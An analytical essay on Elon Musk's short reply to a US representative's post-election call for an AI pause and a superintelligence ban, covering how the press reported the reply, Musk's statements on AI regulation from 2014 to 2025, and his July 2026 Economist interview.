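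Hodak's objection is a more specific form of the complaint Musk may have been making. To enforce a ban on training, a government has to know what the country's large computers are doing. At first, inspectors might need to watch only the biggest data centers. But as methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer chips, so the longer the ban lasted, the smaller the sites inspectors would have to check. A temporary pause raises a milder form of the same problem, because it might end before small sites became powerful enough to matter.

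Hodak's fear is closer to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with its constant surveillance, than to Huxley's novel, where most citizens are too content to need watching. Hendrycks and Hodak have both worked with Musk but disagree with each other, so their views don't help much in guessing his.

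## How the exchange was reported

Very few news outlets reported Musk's reply to Ansari. There appear to be only three original reports in English, Chinese and German, from the Indian agency ANI, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and the Chinese financial news service 财闻 (Caiwen). None of the large American or European news organizations appears to have carried it. Other outlets covered Ansari's demand but did not give Musk's answer prominence. The election posts that had disappeared from his account got far more coverage than the exchange.

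### Three reports of the reply

ANI opened its headline with Musk's phrase. The Milwaukee Sun's reprint let Americans find the story in English but added no new reporting.

The headline in 凤凰网 begins with a Democratic lawmaker's call for a pause, without naming Ansari, and ends with Musk's comment. The article opens with Musk speaking up again after news had spread that he had deleted posts supporting Republicans overnight, so it presents his reply as a continuation of that story. It then quotes Ansari's post and Musk's comment, collects reactions from X users, briefly describes Huxley's novel and ends with what Musk might have meant. It gives "social media platform" as its only source and quotes no interview with Musk or Ansari.

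凤凰网 reported that Musk had not explained whether he supported or rejected the proposal. It said he might have been mocking a future in which Democrats restrict AI, or remarking that AI had become a central issue in American political fights. It did not mention that he might agree with Ansari, or that he might only be complaining about the Democrats' victory.

财闻's report, *美国民主党欲推动超级AI禁令* (2026), appeared four hours later on 东方财富网 (Eastmoney), a portal for Chinese investors. It called the satire in Musk's words self-evident, which is too confident, since 凤凰网 had found a second plausible meaning the same afternoon. The report also took the reply as a warning to investors that computing power and cash flow would no longer be enough to value AI companies once politicians set limits on the technology. Musk's five words contain nothing about share prices, so this is better understood as 财闻's own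 concern. The portal's page links the words "new world" in his reply to the stock quote of a Shanghai company with that name.

Neither Chinese report mentions that in September Musk had backed a call to slow AI development. That was the best available reason to think he might sympathize with Ansari, and without it, readers would find satire the obvious interpretation of his reply.

The translation also led both reports towards reading the phrase as a reference to Huxley. They render it as 美丽新世界 (literally "beautiful new world"), the Chinese title of his novel, and explain that the novel is a dystopia. A Chinese reader would have had little reason to suspect that Musk might have used a common English idiom without thinking of Huxley. 财闻 prints the English words next to its translation, which gives a second source for ANI's wording, although it omits the apostrophe in "It's".

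财闻 covered the legislation in much more detail than 凤凰网, which did not mention the Sanders–Casar bill. 财闻 gave the bill's numbers, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and reported that Sanders introduced his version on 23 September and Casar his a day later. Neither version had got through committee. 财闻 also said that the bill's central term has no workable technical definition. It argued that investors cannot price a ban with unclear limits, so they will mark down AI companies in general.

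财闻 writes that Ansari is a cosponsor of the "ASI Prohibition Act of 2026". Sanders and Casar used a different name when they announced their bill, so this could be the formal title of that bill or a separate bill. 财闻 doesn't say when she signed on. If she did so before the election, her post promoted legislation she had already backed, and Musk was answering one step in a campaign rather than a new idea from the day after a victory. A single sentence in a foreign financial report is not enough to establish the claim, but it can easily be checked against the cosponsor names and dates that Congress publishes.

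### The reactions from X users

凤凰网 wrote that most users did not seem persuaded by Ansari, but the reactions it chose don't show a majority against her. Four are aimed at her and four at Musk.

Two of the four against Ansari were insults, one of which added that her plan could never happen. Another user joked that Democrats had campaigned on gas prices and health care until the day before the vote, then won and wanted to ban all the computers. The fourth argued that a pause might be the stupidest idea ever because other countries would pull far ahead if America stopped, which is the main objection to the Sanders–Casar bill.

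The joke about computers raises a fair question about whether Ansari's demand had a mandate. People who voted for cheaper gas were not voting for an AI pause. But voters don't specifically choose most of what a new majority does, and Ansari was asking her party to make a pause a priority, not claiming that voters had already chosen it.

One user who criticized Musk asked what could be braver than deleting most of one's political posts within 48 hours. The joke plays on "brave" and doesn't work in Chinese, where the novel's title uses "beautiful" instead. It also exaggerates, because the press had documented only two missing posts. Another user wondered what Musk's attitude to AI really was, and someone else answered that he had none and simply lacked principles.

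The last reaction is the most useful for understanding the reply. This user thought that Musk wanted to halt the race because Grok was losing to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and that a pause would put everyone back at the start. The user evidently thought Musk favored a pause, while 财闻 considered it self-evident that he opposed one. The theory about his motive is only partly sound, because some kinds of pause would not let a trailing company catch up.

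Eight reactions can't measure opinion, even among people who saw the posts. People who reply to a politician or a billionaire tend to feel strongly, and X has tended to place paying subscribers' replies higher, so an editor who scrolls from the top doesn't see a random sample. The editor then picks the funny or sharp replies. The same editor could probably have found eight that praised Ansari among a few hundred replies.

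凤凰网 also doesn't specify whether the replies appeared under Ansari's post or Musk's. Someone who writes "you idiot" about the plan is presumably answering Ansari, while the joke about bravery fits better under Musk's post. The two posts have different audiences, so a tally that combines their replies doesn't represent either one. The replies also don't come only from Americans, since anyone with an account can reply.

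A survey of voters would be better evidence, because pollsters try to choose a sample that resembles the electorate. Mark (2026), in *Democrats are pushing to put America's AI industry under federal control*, cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in the midterms. The figure still doesn't show support for a pause, because it combines two issues and counts people who want more data centers together with people who want none.

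### Coverage of Ansari's demand

Tom's Hardware, a site for computer enthusiasts, focused on Ansari's demand and didn't mention Musk in the headline or opening paragraphs. The site printed her post in full and connected it to the local votes on data centers, but warned that those votes had much to do with utility bills and noise rather than with AI in general. The same caution applies to the exit poll.

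The choice of subject affects what readers learn. Tom's Hardware quoted Ansari's exact words in English and described the political setting. 凤凰网 gave her words in translation, mostly to introduce Musk's remark and the jokes that followed, and identified her only by name, party and office.

Mark's article, on the finance site Investment Watch Blog, shows how the demand changed as it spread. Most of the text about Ansari comes from a post by Coin Bureau, a cryptocurrency media company. It begins with the news that Democrats "face a push" for a ban on "day 1", with up to 20 years in prison for violators. "Day 1" is Ansari's phrase, but the prison term comes from Sanders and Casar's bill. Ansari's post mentions no penalty.

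Further down, Coin Bureau did separate Ansari's call from the bill, naming Sanders and Casar as the bill's sponsors and listing the prison term among its provisions. But someone who read only the first sentence would think that Ansari wanted to send AI developers to prison. Coin Bureau also claimed that the bill would do "exactly" what she asked, but her post was much less specific than the bill.

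The post kept the pause and the ban but left out her second demand, regulation. More Democrats could support regulation than either of the other demands, so leaving it out made her position look more extreme than it was. Mark's headline attributed the plan to "Democrats" in general, although few of the party's leading figures had endorsed a pause. After three steps, one representative's request to her party was being reported as something the party was already doing.

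Mark does not mention Musk's reply, but he quotes a report from The Verge, a technology news site, that Democrats planned to investigate Musk's cuts to the government. He follows it with posts about falling semiconductor shares. Like 财闻, he was writing for investors, who had more use for news about possible penalties and hearings than for an unclear remark.

### Why the deleted posts were bigger news

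News of Musk's deleted posts spread widely within two days. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Musk Deletion Some Desks Made a Story Of* (2026) compares how the election coverage of 14 outlets handled the removal of "Vote red today!" Five published a separate story about it, and three others, including Reuters and the BBC, mentioned it in a clause of a longer article. Six did not mention it.

These numbers are rough. Language models produce the site's comparisons, and the count of six outlets that didn't mention the deletion seems to depend on whether an article contains the letters "delet". That test would miss an article that called the post "removed" or "scrubbed", and an outlet that left the deletion out of one article may have reported it in another. Both problems would make the count understate the real coverage. The 14 outlets also aren't a random sample, so eight out of 14 isn't an estimate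 for the press as a whole.

The outlets also differed in how sure they were about the removal. The Daily Beast and Newsmax stated it as fact, while Forbes wrote that Musk "seems to have started" deleting posts and the BBC that the message "appeared to have been deleted". Anyone could check whether a post was gone by looking at the account. 财闻 had much less evidence for the meaning of Musk's reply, but called it obvious.

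The Chinese press also reported the deletion before the reply. 环球时报 published its article, whose headline begins with the word "rare", at 13:42 Beijing time on 5 November, four hours before 凤凰网 reported the reply. The 环球时报 article does not mention Ansari, but this means little because it was 00:42 in New York and Musk may not have answered her yet.

The deletion was easier to report because the post was gone and an archived copy could prove it had existed. It was also part of a story that political desks were already covering, since Musk had spent more than anyone else on the election and appeared to be hiding his part in it. Reporters didn't need to know why he had deleted the post, because the deletion was embarrassing under almost any explanation.

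Musk hadn't said what he thought of a pause, which a reporter would have had to explain in a story about the reply. Without that, a reporter could say only that Musk had made an ambiguous remark about a post by a first-term representative, whose party would not control Congress for another two months. Musk also posts so often that most of what he writes never becomes news.

The reply's brevity was probably not the only obstacle to coverage. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reported Musk's support for a slowdown in September and put his name first in the headline. His position was clear enough to sum up in one verb, "back". The comparison is imperfect because in that case Altman had taken the same side and no election was competing for coverage.

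Some journalists may have missed the reply. If Musk posted it between midnight and 04:42 in Washington, many of the reporters who follow him had just worked through election night and were asleep. By the time they returned, his posts about space lasers and his missing endorsements were easier to write about. The lack of coverage doesn't show how many editors saw the reply and decided against reporting it.

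The deletions got more coverage than the reply mainly because they were easier to report, not because they mattered more. Removing a three-word slogan changed nothing about the election, while the opinion of someone who runs a frontier AI company on whether Congress should halt frontier AI could affect a law. If someone had questioned Musk directly, the reply might have become a much larger story than the deletions.

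Later in November, journalists took more interest in Musk's party loyalties. In *Erst MAGA, jetzt moderat*, an analysis on the Swiss news site watson, Schütt (2026) describes Musk, Altman and other technology billionaires as moving closer to the Democrats again after betting on Trump and losing. Musk's view of Ansari's demand would help show how far that change went, because he gives up little by sounding friendlier, whereas a pause could stop his own company's next model.

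## Musk's warnings and calls for regulation, 2014 to 2025

Musk had been talking publicly about AI regulation for twelve years by the time Ansari posted her demand. He had called for some kind of oversight many times and for a pause at least twice, in 2017 and 2023.

### Early warnings, 2014 to 2017

At an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, an audience member asked Musk what he thought of AI and whether he planned to enter the field, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual*. Musk didn't answer the question about his plans. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared its developers to a man in a story who summons a demon, sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it, and said that this "doesn't work out."

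Musk's demon remark made the headlines, but he also said he was coming round to the idea of "some regulatory oversight", perhaps by international bodies as well as national governments. Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) overstates this as a strong call for strict regulation. He named no agency or rule and did not mention a pause.

Musk entered the field the following year, when he cofounded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab and became its biggest initial donor. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes his claim that he used his only one-on-one meeting with Barack Obama "to encourage AI regulation". They had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. According to techyes' *Musk's broader AI safety commitment or lack thereof comes up*, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, the company's lawyer sounded doubtful and asked whether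 any press report or White House statement supported the claim. It seems to rest on Musk's word, though it fits what he had said in public four months before the dinner.

Musk made his most detailed early appeal for regulation on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk said they would do everything better than people, then turned to something that worried him more. He makes two separate arguments for regulation in the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*.

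The first was that governments normally regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested, and that companies then resist for years. Musk thought society could survive this delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures harm some people without threatening everyone. He considered AI a risk to civilization as a whole, so "by the time we are reactive" it would be too late.

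The second was about competition. Musk argued that a company that declines to build AI will be crushed by a rival that builds it, and that its shareholders will ask why it isn't moving faster, so even a worried company keeps going. He wanted regulators to tell all the companies at once that "you all need to really pause and make sure this is safe". Companies could continue once regulators were convinced it was safe, but "otherwise, slow down."

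This is the closest Musk came in those years to what Ansari later asked for. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it would require companies to wait for a regulator's approval. But Musk was describing a power a regulator should have, and he did not ask the governors to halt anything that summer. He also said he was "against over regulation for sure". KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reports that when some governors doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development, he told them government should first gain "insight" into the research.

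KPBS cites a Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd in which some critics were already arguing that Musk cared less about saving the world than about "buffing his brand". A pause for every team would also have served his competitive interests in 2017, because it would have held back Google, a stronger rival to OpenAI. Musk was still on OpenAI's board, and he later said he had helped create it as "a counterweight to Google".

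Two of Musk's tweets from the summer of 2017 concern international risks (reproduced in Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*). In August he wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", and in September that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo". He saw the race itself as a danger, while opponents of a pause usually treat the race with China as a reason to keep going.

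### The pause letter of March 2023

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, after what the Wall Street Journal described as a power struggle with Sam Altman. OpenAI then became the leader in the field, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time, in March 2023. That month Musk told Tesla investors that "some kind of, like, regulatory authority" should oversee AI development.

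About two weeks after GPT-4's release, news outlets reported that Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn had helped found, organized the letter. The first signatories, about 1,100 people, included Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The total later passed 31,000. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, warned that Time could not verify every signature, and Altman's name appeared on the list and then disappeared. Musk has since discussed signing the letter, so his signature is not in doubt.

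The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

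Labs could go on selling and improving the systems they already had. During the six months, they and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked governments for many measures, including new AI regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated material, a certification system, and liability for harm.

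In 2023 Musk signed a letter calling for two of the three measures Ansari later demanded, a pause and regulation, and accepted that governments might have to impose the pause. The letter did not call for a ban on superintelligence, although the signatories asked whether people should develop minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also set a minimum length for the pause, which Ansari did not.

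Kahn points out that nobody had defined how to measure a model's "power" or explained how verification would work. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because it would delay useful applications in health and education. He also thought that only governments could enforce it, and that governments should not pause technologies they don't understand. The computational linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter exaggerated what the technology could do and distracted from harms it was already causing, and Narayanan suspected the companies would benefit.

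Even some people who shared the signatories' fears thought a pause wouldn't work. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, argued that the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "sort of a collective action problem". Musk had made the same argument in 2017, but he used it to explain why regulators should stop everyone together.

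No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. The AI industry "largely ignored" the request, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). In May 2023 many industry leaders signed a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but it did not call for a pause. Altman, who had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", signed it. Musk's name was missing, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). He had been giving the same warning for nine years and is very unlikely to have disagreed with it, so the absence of his signature from a statement is weak evidence of what he thinks.

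At the VivaTech conference in France in June, Musk said of his decision to sign, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," adding that he had wanted to state "for the record" that there should be one. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) also reports his renewed call for strong regulation.

### xAI and the suspicion that he wanted time to catch up

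Musk founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March 2023, almost two weeks before the letter's date, according to Nevada business records cited in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. The public learned of it in April. Around the same time, PC Gamer's *Calling for a pause on AI experimentation then spending millions on GPUs* repeated a rumor that he had bought 10,000 GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI models. He announced xAI on 12 July and said two days later that it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz's *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (2023).

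The timing led to an accusation of self-interest, because a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held OpenAI in place while Musk's new company caught up. Many of the other signatories had no such interest, but they hadn't known about Musk's.

At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. That explains why he felt free to ignore the letter, but not why he kept quiet about the company. The same account places his signing shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada filing dates the incorporation before the signing, which makes his silence look worse. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that despite the risks he described, he was building a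 company "in the exact same space", Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports.

On the day he launched xAI, Musk explained the decision in an online discussion with Reps. Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. He said he would "press pause" on really advanced AI if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic." NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* sums this up as "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em". Because he thought someone was going to build superintelligence, he preferred to "grow an AI in a good way".

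The good way he had in mind was to make the AI "maximally curious". He thought such a system would preserve humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. He distrusted programming morality into an AI because someone must choose whose morality to use and the result might turn into its opposite. A serious weakness of his plan is that curiosity about people need not include concern for their welfare, just as biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) describes how Musk went further two days later and argued that a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity. He said his company aimed to build AI at least as intelligent as a human and hoped to rival OpenAI in reaching superintelligence, which Ansari wants to ban.

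The catch-up theory is plausible but hard to prove. xAI released its chatbot Grok in November 2023. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* notes that this did not strictly breach the letter, because seven months had passed and xAI did not rank Grok above GPT-4. It also shows how much a pause would have helped xAI, a new company that was approaching the leader's level soon after the six months would have ended.

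Musk said in June, after the letter had failed, that he had expected everyone to ignore it. If that's true, he can't have been counting on it to gain time, but someone who had hoped to gain time would have had good reason to say the same thing. His 2017 appeal is better evidence of sincerity because xAI didn't exist then, but it isn't conclusive, since OpenAI was behind Google. Both times Musk called for a pause, the lab he was involved with was behind, so his fear of AI and his business interest each gave him a reason to want one.

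His requests for regulation became milder at the launch. He suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about AI before moving to "oversight, with consultation with industry", and thought an industry body like the Motion Picture Association, which rates films, might be useful. He still said regulation was needed to stop companies from taking "dangerous" short-cuts, according to NTD's *Pro-China Elon Musk Says CCP Concerned About AI Risks*.

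He also said that China would be willing to join an international framework. On a recent trip he had told senior officials there that a superintelligence could unseat the Communist Party, and he thought they had understood. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, doubted that Beijing would slow down or act constructively. Musk's claim depends on his own impression of private meetings, and he acknowledged having business interests in China. Still, he presented China as a possible partner in regulation when others were using it as the main argument against a pause.

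### The Senate forum of September 2023

On 13 September 2023 Musk joined Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others at a closed meeting on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had organized. More than 60 senators came to the morning session. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that "every single person" raised a hand. Musk remembered "almost everyone" raising a hand.

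Outside, Musk told reporters that AI needed "a referee", as sports do. He called for a federal department of AI, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023), and thought the country would probably get a separate agency "at some point", like those that regulate aviation and communications. But he thought Congress was "not yet" ready. In the process he had in mind, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*, a group would study the technology and then propose rules, industry would object, and the eventual consensus would become law.

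He had also asked the governors for "insight" first. That sequence would take years, though, and six months before he spoke to the senators, he had signed a demand for labs to stop immediately. Nothing in the reports suggests that he asked them for a pause.

*Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) quotes an unnamed attendee, according to whom Musk told senators in the meeting to worry less about self-driving cars than about "deeper AI". Edgerton thinks this referred to deep learning, but self-driving cars use deep learning too. Musk more likely meant systems with broad intelligence, since he went on to describe data centers big enough to see from space. The distinction was reasonable, and also convenient for the head of a carmaker developing self-driving technology.

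### California's SB 1047

Musk's next important intervention concerned SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, wrote to regulate the most expensive AI models. According to Quartz, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or passed a threshold of computing power. Developers would have had to test these models for safety, put safeguards in place and be able to shut a model down completely. The state's attorney general could have taken action against a developer whose model caused "severe harm".

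The bill divided the industry and the Democrats. OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and Khanna opposed it, while Anthropic gave it cautious support (Fortune, 2024). On 26 August 2024 Musk called it "a tough call and will make some people upset" but posted that California "should probably pass" it. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years and compared AI to any other product that poses a potential risk (Fortune, 2024).

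The Assembly passed the bill two days later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

This is probably the best evidence that Musk's support for regulation was sincere. xAI was training frontier models by then and would very likely have had to obey the law, although it has since challenged other AI laws in court. Musk also had little to gain politically, having endorsed Trump the month before. He may have wanted to hurt OpenAI, which he was suing and which the bill would have burdened at least as much as xAI, but a law that treats both companies alike is a poor way to hurt one of them.

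At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he had ever posted about AI regulation on Twitter or X, and Musk said he didn't know off the top of his head. He had done so at least twice, in the SB 1047 post and in April 2023, when he wrote "Good news!" about Schumer's early work on AI legislation.

SB 1047, however, would not have imposed a pause. Companies that met its safety requirements could have trained larger models as fast as they liked. Musk's endorsement of the bill is relevant to only one of Ansari's three demands, the one for regulation.

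### How likely he thought disaster was

Musk gave no odds in 2014 or 2017, but the only outcome in his demon story was a bad one. From 2023 he usually described a good outcome as more likely than a bad one. At the launch of xAI he said the bad scenario was "not 0%". After the Senate forum he told reporters, "There is some chance above zero that AI will kill us all," adding that he thought the chance was low.

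In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk again said AI would "most likely" be good, and that if it turned out badly he would still want to be alive to see it. He had said much the same in France two years earlier.

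These statements are compatible, because a 20 percent chance of disaster leaves an 80 percent chance of something else. But "low" is a strange word for that risk. Musk had told the governors that nobody would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration, which would never approve a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. His figure is a guess, so small changes in it mean little. But if he took it literally, even the lower end would justify much stricter rules than SB 1047.

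### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with the much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Ansari's third demand is close to this, but her post includes no conditions for ending the ban.

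More than 800 people had signed when the institute announced it, including Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Musk had not signed, and Futurism names him among the notable absences, pointing out that he had signed the 2023 letter.

Musk probably had the chance to sign. Tegmark writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies, and that none signed. Tegmark divides people who worry about AI into those who want to race to superintelligence "safely", usually because they think someone will build it anyway, and those who don't want to race at all. Musk's reason for founding xAI puts him in the first group.

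Musk's missing signature reveals little about him in particular, since every other chief executive whom Tegmark invited also declined to sign. He had also not signed the 2023 extinction statement, though he agreed with its message. This time he had a more obvious reason to refuse, because signing would have meant calling for a ban on something his own company was trying to build.

### What stayed the same and what changed

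Musk consistently held that advanced AI could destroy civilization and that someone outside the companies should oversee them. He called for "regulatory oversight" in 2014, a body like the aviation regulator in 2017, and a "referee" in 2023, and he supported a specific bill in 2024. He never said in much detail what the overseer should forbid. He had also favored studying the technology before writing rules since at least 2017, so his caution at the Senate forum was at least partly consistent with his earlier position.

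His view of a pause changed more. In 2017 he wanted regulators to be able to impose one on every company, and in March 2023 he signed a request for an immediate one. By July 2023 he still liked the idea but considered it unrealistic, and by July 2026 he was saying that AI could not be stopped. He seems to have lost confidence that a pause could happen, rather than decided that it would be harmful. This matters for Ansari's demand because a law passed by Congress might address doubts about whether a pause is possible, but not doubts about whether it would do harm.

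There is no sign that Musk supported a lasting ban on superintelligence between 2014 and 2025. In 2014 he made rockets and cars and was worried about other people's AI research, but by 2025 a ban would have applied to his own research too.

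## The July 2026 Economist interview

In an interview The Economist published on 23 July 2026, Musk told its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, why he no longer expected anyone to stop AI. They talked for about 90 minutes at Tesla's factory in Texas, and AI took up most of the first half hour. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls it his first extended interview since SpaceX went public, so investors were part of his audience.

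### His forecasts for 2036

Musk guessed that AI would exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, according to a transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*. He said AI would then do everything better than people "apart from being human, perhaps". He thought it already wrote software better than at least 90 percent of professional engineers. He expected it to surpass people at other computer work very soon, and at physical work once there were enough capable robots.

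Musk thought the most likely result was "an age of amazing abundance", barring something like a world war. He predicted that work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables when the store sells better ones, and that money wouldn't matter by 2036. Until then, he said, the Treasury should send people checks. He didn't expect this to cause inflation, because robots would increase the supply of goods faster than the government increased the supply of money. His reasoning holds if output grows that fast, but the first people to lose their jobs would need checks before most of the extra goods existed. Musk admitted that the transition would be "bumpy".

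Musk also thought humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years. He argued that AI would surpass human intelligence by far more than humans surpass chimpanzees, and nobody expects chimpanzees to be in charge. He called it vanity to think that he could control such a system. He hoped to give AI good values, above all truth-seeking and curiosity, as he had proposed when he launched xAI.

The forecast of abundance is hard to reconcile with the loss of control. Without control, people will have abundance only if the AI's goals allow it. Chimpanzees are a worrying comparison, because humans bear them no ill will and have still cleared so much of their forest that the species is endangered. Musk could answer that nobody designed humans to care about chimpanzees, whereas companies can try to design AI with human welfare as a goal. But his optimism would then depend on his method for instilling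 values, and he gave no evidence that it works.

### The stop button

Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had asked for a slowdown in 2023 and had more recently put the chance of robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Musk played down the 2023 letter, calling himself one signatory among "like 500 people". He said the risk was still "not zero", but he had decided to "look on the bright side". He couldn't see a way to stop AI's momentum, and he sometimes thought that "even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because abundance was the most likely outcome.

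Musk claimed that nobody can stop AI and that stopping it would probably be a mistake. From these claims he concluded that people should "enjoy the ride" and reduce the danger where they can. Either claim could be wrong without the other. If governments could stop AI, his advice would depend entirely on whether they should. If stopping AI would be wise but impossible, the sensible response would be to look for ways to make it possible, or at least to slow AI down, rather than to enjoy the ride.

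Musk supported the feasibility claim mostly with his own history. He had stayed out of AI for a long time, then helped create OpenAI, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which he now considered the leader. He had not meant to speed AI up, but, he said, "all roads lead to acceleration". This history shows that founding another lab is a poor way to slow a race. It is weak evidence about what a law could do, because no government had tried to halt development during those years. Musk also said, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". That is surely true of him, but Ansari later addressed her demand to a party about to control Congress.

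Musk's argument about China is stronger. He pointed out that the US government has no authority over Chinese companies, which were doing well with relatively few chips. He expected China's electricity production to reach about four times America's and saw "a good chance" that Chinese companies would lead at some point. An American law alone would therefore not stop AI worldwide, though an agreement between the two governments might. Later in the interview, Musk said those governments should be the ones to act against a dangerous model.

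The value claim has a different weakness, because a risk can be unacceptable even when the outcome will probably be good. Someone playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will probably survive, but still shouldn't play. Minton Beddoes made the same point by asking whether Musk would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up. He replied, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," which returns to feasibility and doesn't address whether pressing the button would be right. When she asked if he still believed the 10 to 20 percent figure, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. A summary published with a transcript of The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a shorter clip, says he maintained the figure, but he neither confirmed nor withdrew it.

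Musk's claim can hold despite the revolver example if the button stops AI forever. If a world of abundance is worth twice as much as today's and extinction is worth nothing, going ahead with a 20 percent risk of extinction has an expected value of 1.6 times today's world. Stopping forever would then be the worse choice for anyone willing to decide by expected value. That position is coherent, though many people would refuse to gamble with everyone's lives on those terms.

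Musk's argument is weaker against Ansari's pause than against her ban, because a pause delays abundance without giving it up. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Around 60 million people die each year from all causes, and even excellent AI medicine could not have saved all of them. A one-year pause that lowered the risk by that much would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average. If researchers learned nothing useful during the year, the delay would be a pure loss. The case for a pause therefore depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI, which Musk did not discuss.

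Musk also hedged the remark with "at times", "perhaps" and "probably", and said that AI could take him from exhilaration to terror within a day. The Economist wrote that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". That is true, although telling shareholders that money will be irrelevant in ten years would not normally support a share price.

Minton Beddoes suggested that frightened voters might try to stop AI and elect a far-left government. Musk called the future "exhilarating and terrifying". When she asked what governments should do, he said that the AI companies should coordinate and point out problems in each other's models.

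### The plan for labs to review one another

Musk made his proposal in response to *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published the week before. The two men had talked for a few hours before the essay came out. Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a standards body for frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under federal oversight. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's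 chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea.

Musk wanted a quicker, looser arrangement to start "immediately". The heads of the leading labs would hold a call every week or two to discuss safety and security. Before a company released a model far more intelligent than any existing one, its rivals would get a week or two to test it. They would send it questions over the internet without receiving a copy. They would tell the developer about anything dangerous they found, and would go to the government only if the developer did nothing about a serious danger. The government could then limit the release. Musk wanted to include Chinese labs, with the Chinese government playing the same role.

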